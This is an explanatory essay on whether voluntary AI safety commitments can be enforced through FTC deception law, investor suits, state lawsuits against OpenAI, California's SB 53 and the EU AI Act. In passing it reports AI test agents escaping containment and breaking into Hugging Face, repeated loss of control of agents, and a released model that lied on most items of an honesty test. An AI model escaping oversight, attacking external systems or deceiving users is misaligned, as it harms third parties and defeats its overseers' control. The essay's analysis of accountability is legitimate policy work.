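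In January, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, if the company names it. They could also ask who chose the auditor, what other business it does with the company, and which risks the contract leaves out. A company could answer these questions without revealing anything about its models. The auditor's findings will stay with the board unless the company publishes them or has agreed to let the auditor do so.

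## When does a voluntary promise become enforceable?

President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still break the law if it misled customers or investors. A legislature can also copy the promise into a statute. In a deception case, the court decides whether the company misled people, while a statute can require the promised conduct itself.

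### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a company must have said, done or left out something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning that it could affect what those consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

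The Federal Trade Commission built much of American privacy enforcement on its power to act against deceptive business practices. Most companies had no general federal duty to publish a privacy policy, but a company that published one and ignored it had misled its users. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had promised users their photos would disappear when recipients could easily keep them.

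The FTC typically responds to a first offence with an order, often lasting 20 years, and the company pays a penalty only if it breaks that order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without a fine, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

Two AI promises show how much wording matters. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, and then released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. By contrast, the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

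| Element | xAI's 50% limit | Helping with society's greatest challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead | Probably, unless xAI had made its exception for coding models clear | Hard to show, since almost any useful project keeps the promise |
| Reasonable consumers | A customer who read the rule could expect it to cover every model | Most people would hear only good intentions |
| Material | Arguable, since a programmer may care more about speed and price | Unlikely to affect anyone's choice of chatbot |

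Even a case based on the precise promise would be difficult. The FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim is material, but xAI could try to show that hardly any customers had read its framework. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, but it takes a greater legal risk if it abandons the practice and leaves the promise on its website.

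Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker promises, which are easier to keep but less useful to the public. A lawyer worried about the FTC will prefer "may" to "will", and Google made that change to its safety framework in 2025.

The FTC has acted against precise claims about AI products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests put the figure at 53%. But as far as the public record shows, the FTC has never enforced a company's White House or Seoul commitments or its safety framework. The agency may be reluctant to do so. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled its own order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

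### Misleading investors

Investors can sue a company over a false statement that mattered to the price of its shares. They usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their losses. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on general boasts such as "we are committed to safety".

A voluntary safety statement can still lead to legal action, as it did for the mining company Vale. In 2019 one of its dams in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The American securities regulator accused Vale of telling investors, partly in its voluntary sustainability reports, that all its dams were certified stable, when it had obtained some of the certificates improperly. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. A comparable AI case would need a similarly checkable statement, such as "outside experts tested this model before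 release", and a loss that investors could trace to it.

Stock-market listings increase the legal risk for AI companies. People who buy shares in a public offering can usually sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving that it intended to deceive them. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026. A safety promise in such a document would be easier to enforce than the same promise on a blog, so the company's lawyers would probably surround it with warnings. No investor is known to have won a case over a broken AI safety pledge.

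### What California accuses OpenAI of

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

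Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly assured people it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain the models. Bonta calls these assurances misleading and also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. But the complaint's opening paragraphs, which summarise the case, mention neither the White House promises nor the Seoul commitments.

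This makes sense as a legal strategy because an assurance about how a company tests its models now is easier to disprove than a general promise from 2023. OpenAI could argue that it was keeping its promise to the White House to red-team its models, because the agents escaped during a test.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise by OpenAI, because Bonta can argue that unsafe testing itself endangers the public. If California wins on that claim alone, the case will show that a court can make an AI company test more safely, but not that the company's public assurances are legally binding.

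The state also has powers that the parliamentarians who wrote to Google lacked. Bonta's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, which has told the office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the state. No court has decided who is right. But OpenAI must already answer questions, and a court can judge it and impose consequences, so the case meets Bovens's definition of accountability better than any of the voluntary programmes do.

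Florida had sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to users of ChatGPT. The complaint opens with a screenshot of the company's parental-controls page, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads, in full, "Not so." The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation, 10,000 violations could cost OpenAI up to $100 million. This case too concerns what a company told customers about its product, rather than what it promised a government.

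In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had all signed the September accord. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, then cites the companies' own warnings about AI. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The groups argue that companies must stop if they know their technology is this dangerous and can't reliably control it.

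The groups may struggle to get a ruling on this argument, because private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. A victory could also give other companies a reason to say less about the dangers, because it would show that a frank warning can become evidence against the company that gave it.

OpenAI's origins as a charity provide another route to enforcement. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the two states' attorneys general told OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission already required it to deploy AI safely, and that they would enforce this. Few other AI companies began as charities, so this route is mostly limited to OpenAI.

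### How a Seoul promise became law

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". California made much the same promise a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the official digest, reproduced by Plural Policy, the law requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to implement matters most, because a company that publishes a framework but ignores it now breaks the law.

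Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 with some additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026). The European Union had chosen a different design. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply.

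| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a framework | Write, publish and follow a framework | Much the same as California | Assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code give the regulator a framework |
| Coverage | Companies that sign | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California | Generally, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
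| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | February 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Known penalties | None | None | Not yet in force | None |

The operations in the table are the calculations a computer performs to train a model. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and comes with no minimum revenue, so it covers smaller companies. California's law covers companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, but leaves out signatories whose revenue is below its minimum.

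The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer at California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, and the state's largest penalty for a violation is $1 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that companies made reasonably and in good faith. They narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that companies use internally, and asked for confidential summaries instead. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes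 the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

These changes soon mattered because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, about which the public learns little under the law. State officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California then had to sue under much older laws.

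Companies can still rewrite their frameworks. California requires them to publish the changed version and justify the change within 30 days, whereas the similar promise made in Seoul had no deadline. A company can therefore legally remove an expensive commitment as long as it explains why.

In Europe, signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have the legal duties behind it. Meta refused, so it has to show the regulator that it complies by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral, which never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, signed the whole code. A signatory must send its framework to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce risks. The European system therefore gives the regulator more power than California's does, but the public may learn less from it.

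### The first accusations under SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

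OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have judged that risk carefully in private, but outsiders can check this accusation much more easily than most complaints about safety promises, because they only need to see whether the published documents contain the tiers.

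Signatories to the European code must assess the same four dangers, so wording from a voluntary code now appears in a document that California can enforce. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, but a finding that it had broken the law might embarrass it more than the fine.

The watchdog had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Before SB 53, nobody had the authority to settle such a dispute. A court now does, but only the attorney general can bring the case, and Bonta has not publicly sought a penalty for either alleged breach. The opening paragraphs of the November complaint don't mention SB 53. Bonta may consider the evidence weak or prefer laws that let the state challenge the unsafe testing directly.

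### A federal duty that disappeared

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks with the government. On 30 October, President Biden made part of that promise mandatory. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing especially powerful models to report on their training, their security and the results of their red-team tests. The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California later adopted.

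This duty went beyond the voluntary promise because a company could not decline to answer. But companies had to report the results only to the government, not the public, and they didn't have to fix the problems their testers found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, which left only the companies' voluntary promises to share information. A president can revoke an executive order quickly, but a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. As a statute, SB 53 is better protected than the federal duty was, although it immediately became "a top target in Washington", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

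### First step or substitute?

On one reading of these events, soft law prepares the way for binding law. Companies try a practice voluntarily, and legislators see that it is feasible, then pass a statute requiring everyone to follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus among state legislators on safety frameworks, despite federal opposition.

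The sequence of events fits this reading but doesn't establish the cause. Advocates of the first-step view would have to show that California would otherwise have acted later or passed a weaker law. Its legislators were already interested in safety plans before the Seoul summit. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required such plans and held developers liable for some serious harms. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

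Those experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. A month later, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, credited their recommendations for the bill's new transparency duties (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). When Newsom signed the bill, he pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Neither explanation depends on the Seoul promises, but the promises could still have had an indirect influence, because the experts could examine frameworks that companies had already published.

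A company may oppose a law that requires what it already does voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it.

The opposing view is that promises replace stronger laws. To prove this, its advocates would have to find a legislator who dropped or weakened a bill because companies had already made voluntary promises. The experiments on environmental programmes make this plausible, but the history of SB 1047 doesn't prove it. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. Companies would also have lobbied against liability even if they had never promised anything.

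In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with CAISI. If California had agreed, signing a voluntary agreement would have replaced a legal duty. SB 53, as enacted, does not exempt companies that sign such agreements from publishing and following a framework.

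The promises may have affected what the law contains more than whether it passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the veto, state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less. The duty to publish a framework, which most large developers had already accepted, survived the lobbying over SB 53, but the larger penalties did not. This fits both readings, since the promise became law but the law went little further. To separate them, researchers could test whether duties that companies had already accepted were more likely to survive successive drafts of bills in several states, after accounting for each duty's cost.

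American legislators all had the same company promises in front of them, but three states passed laws and Congress did not, so the promises alone can't explain either result. State politics, lobbying and accidents must have mattered too. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, about a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The attack is a likelier explanation for the reversal than the promises OpenAI made in 2023 and 2024, which had not stopped it from opposing the law.
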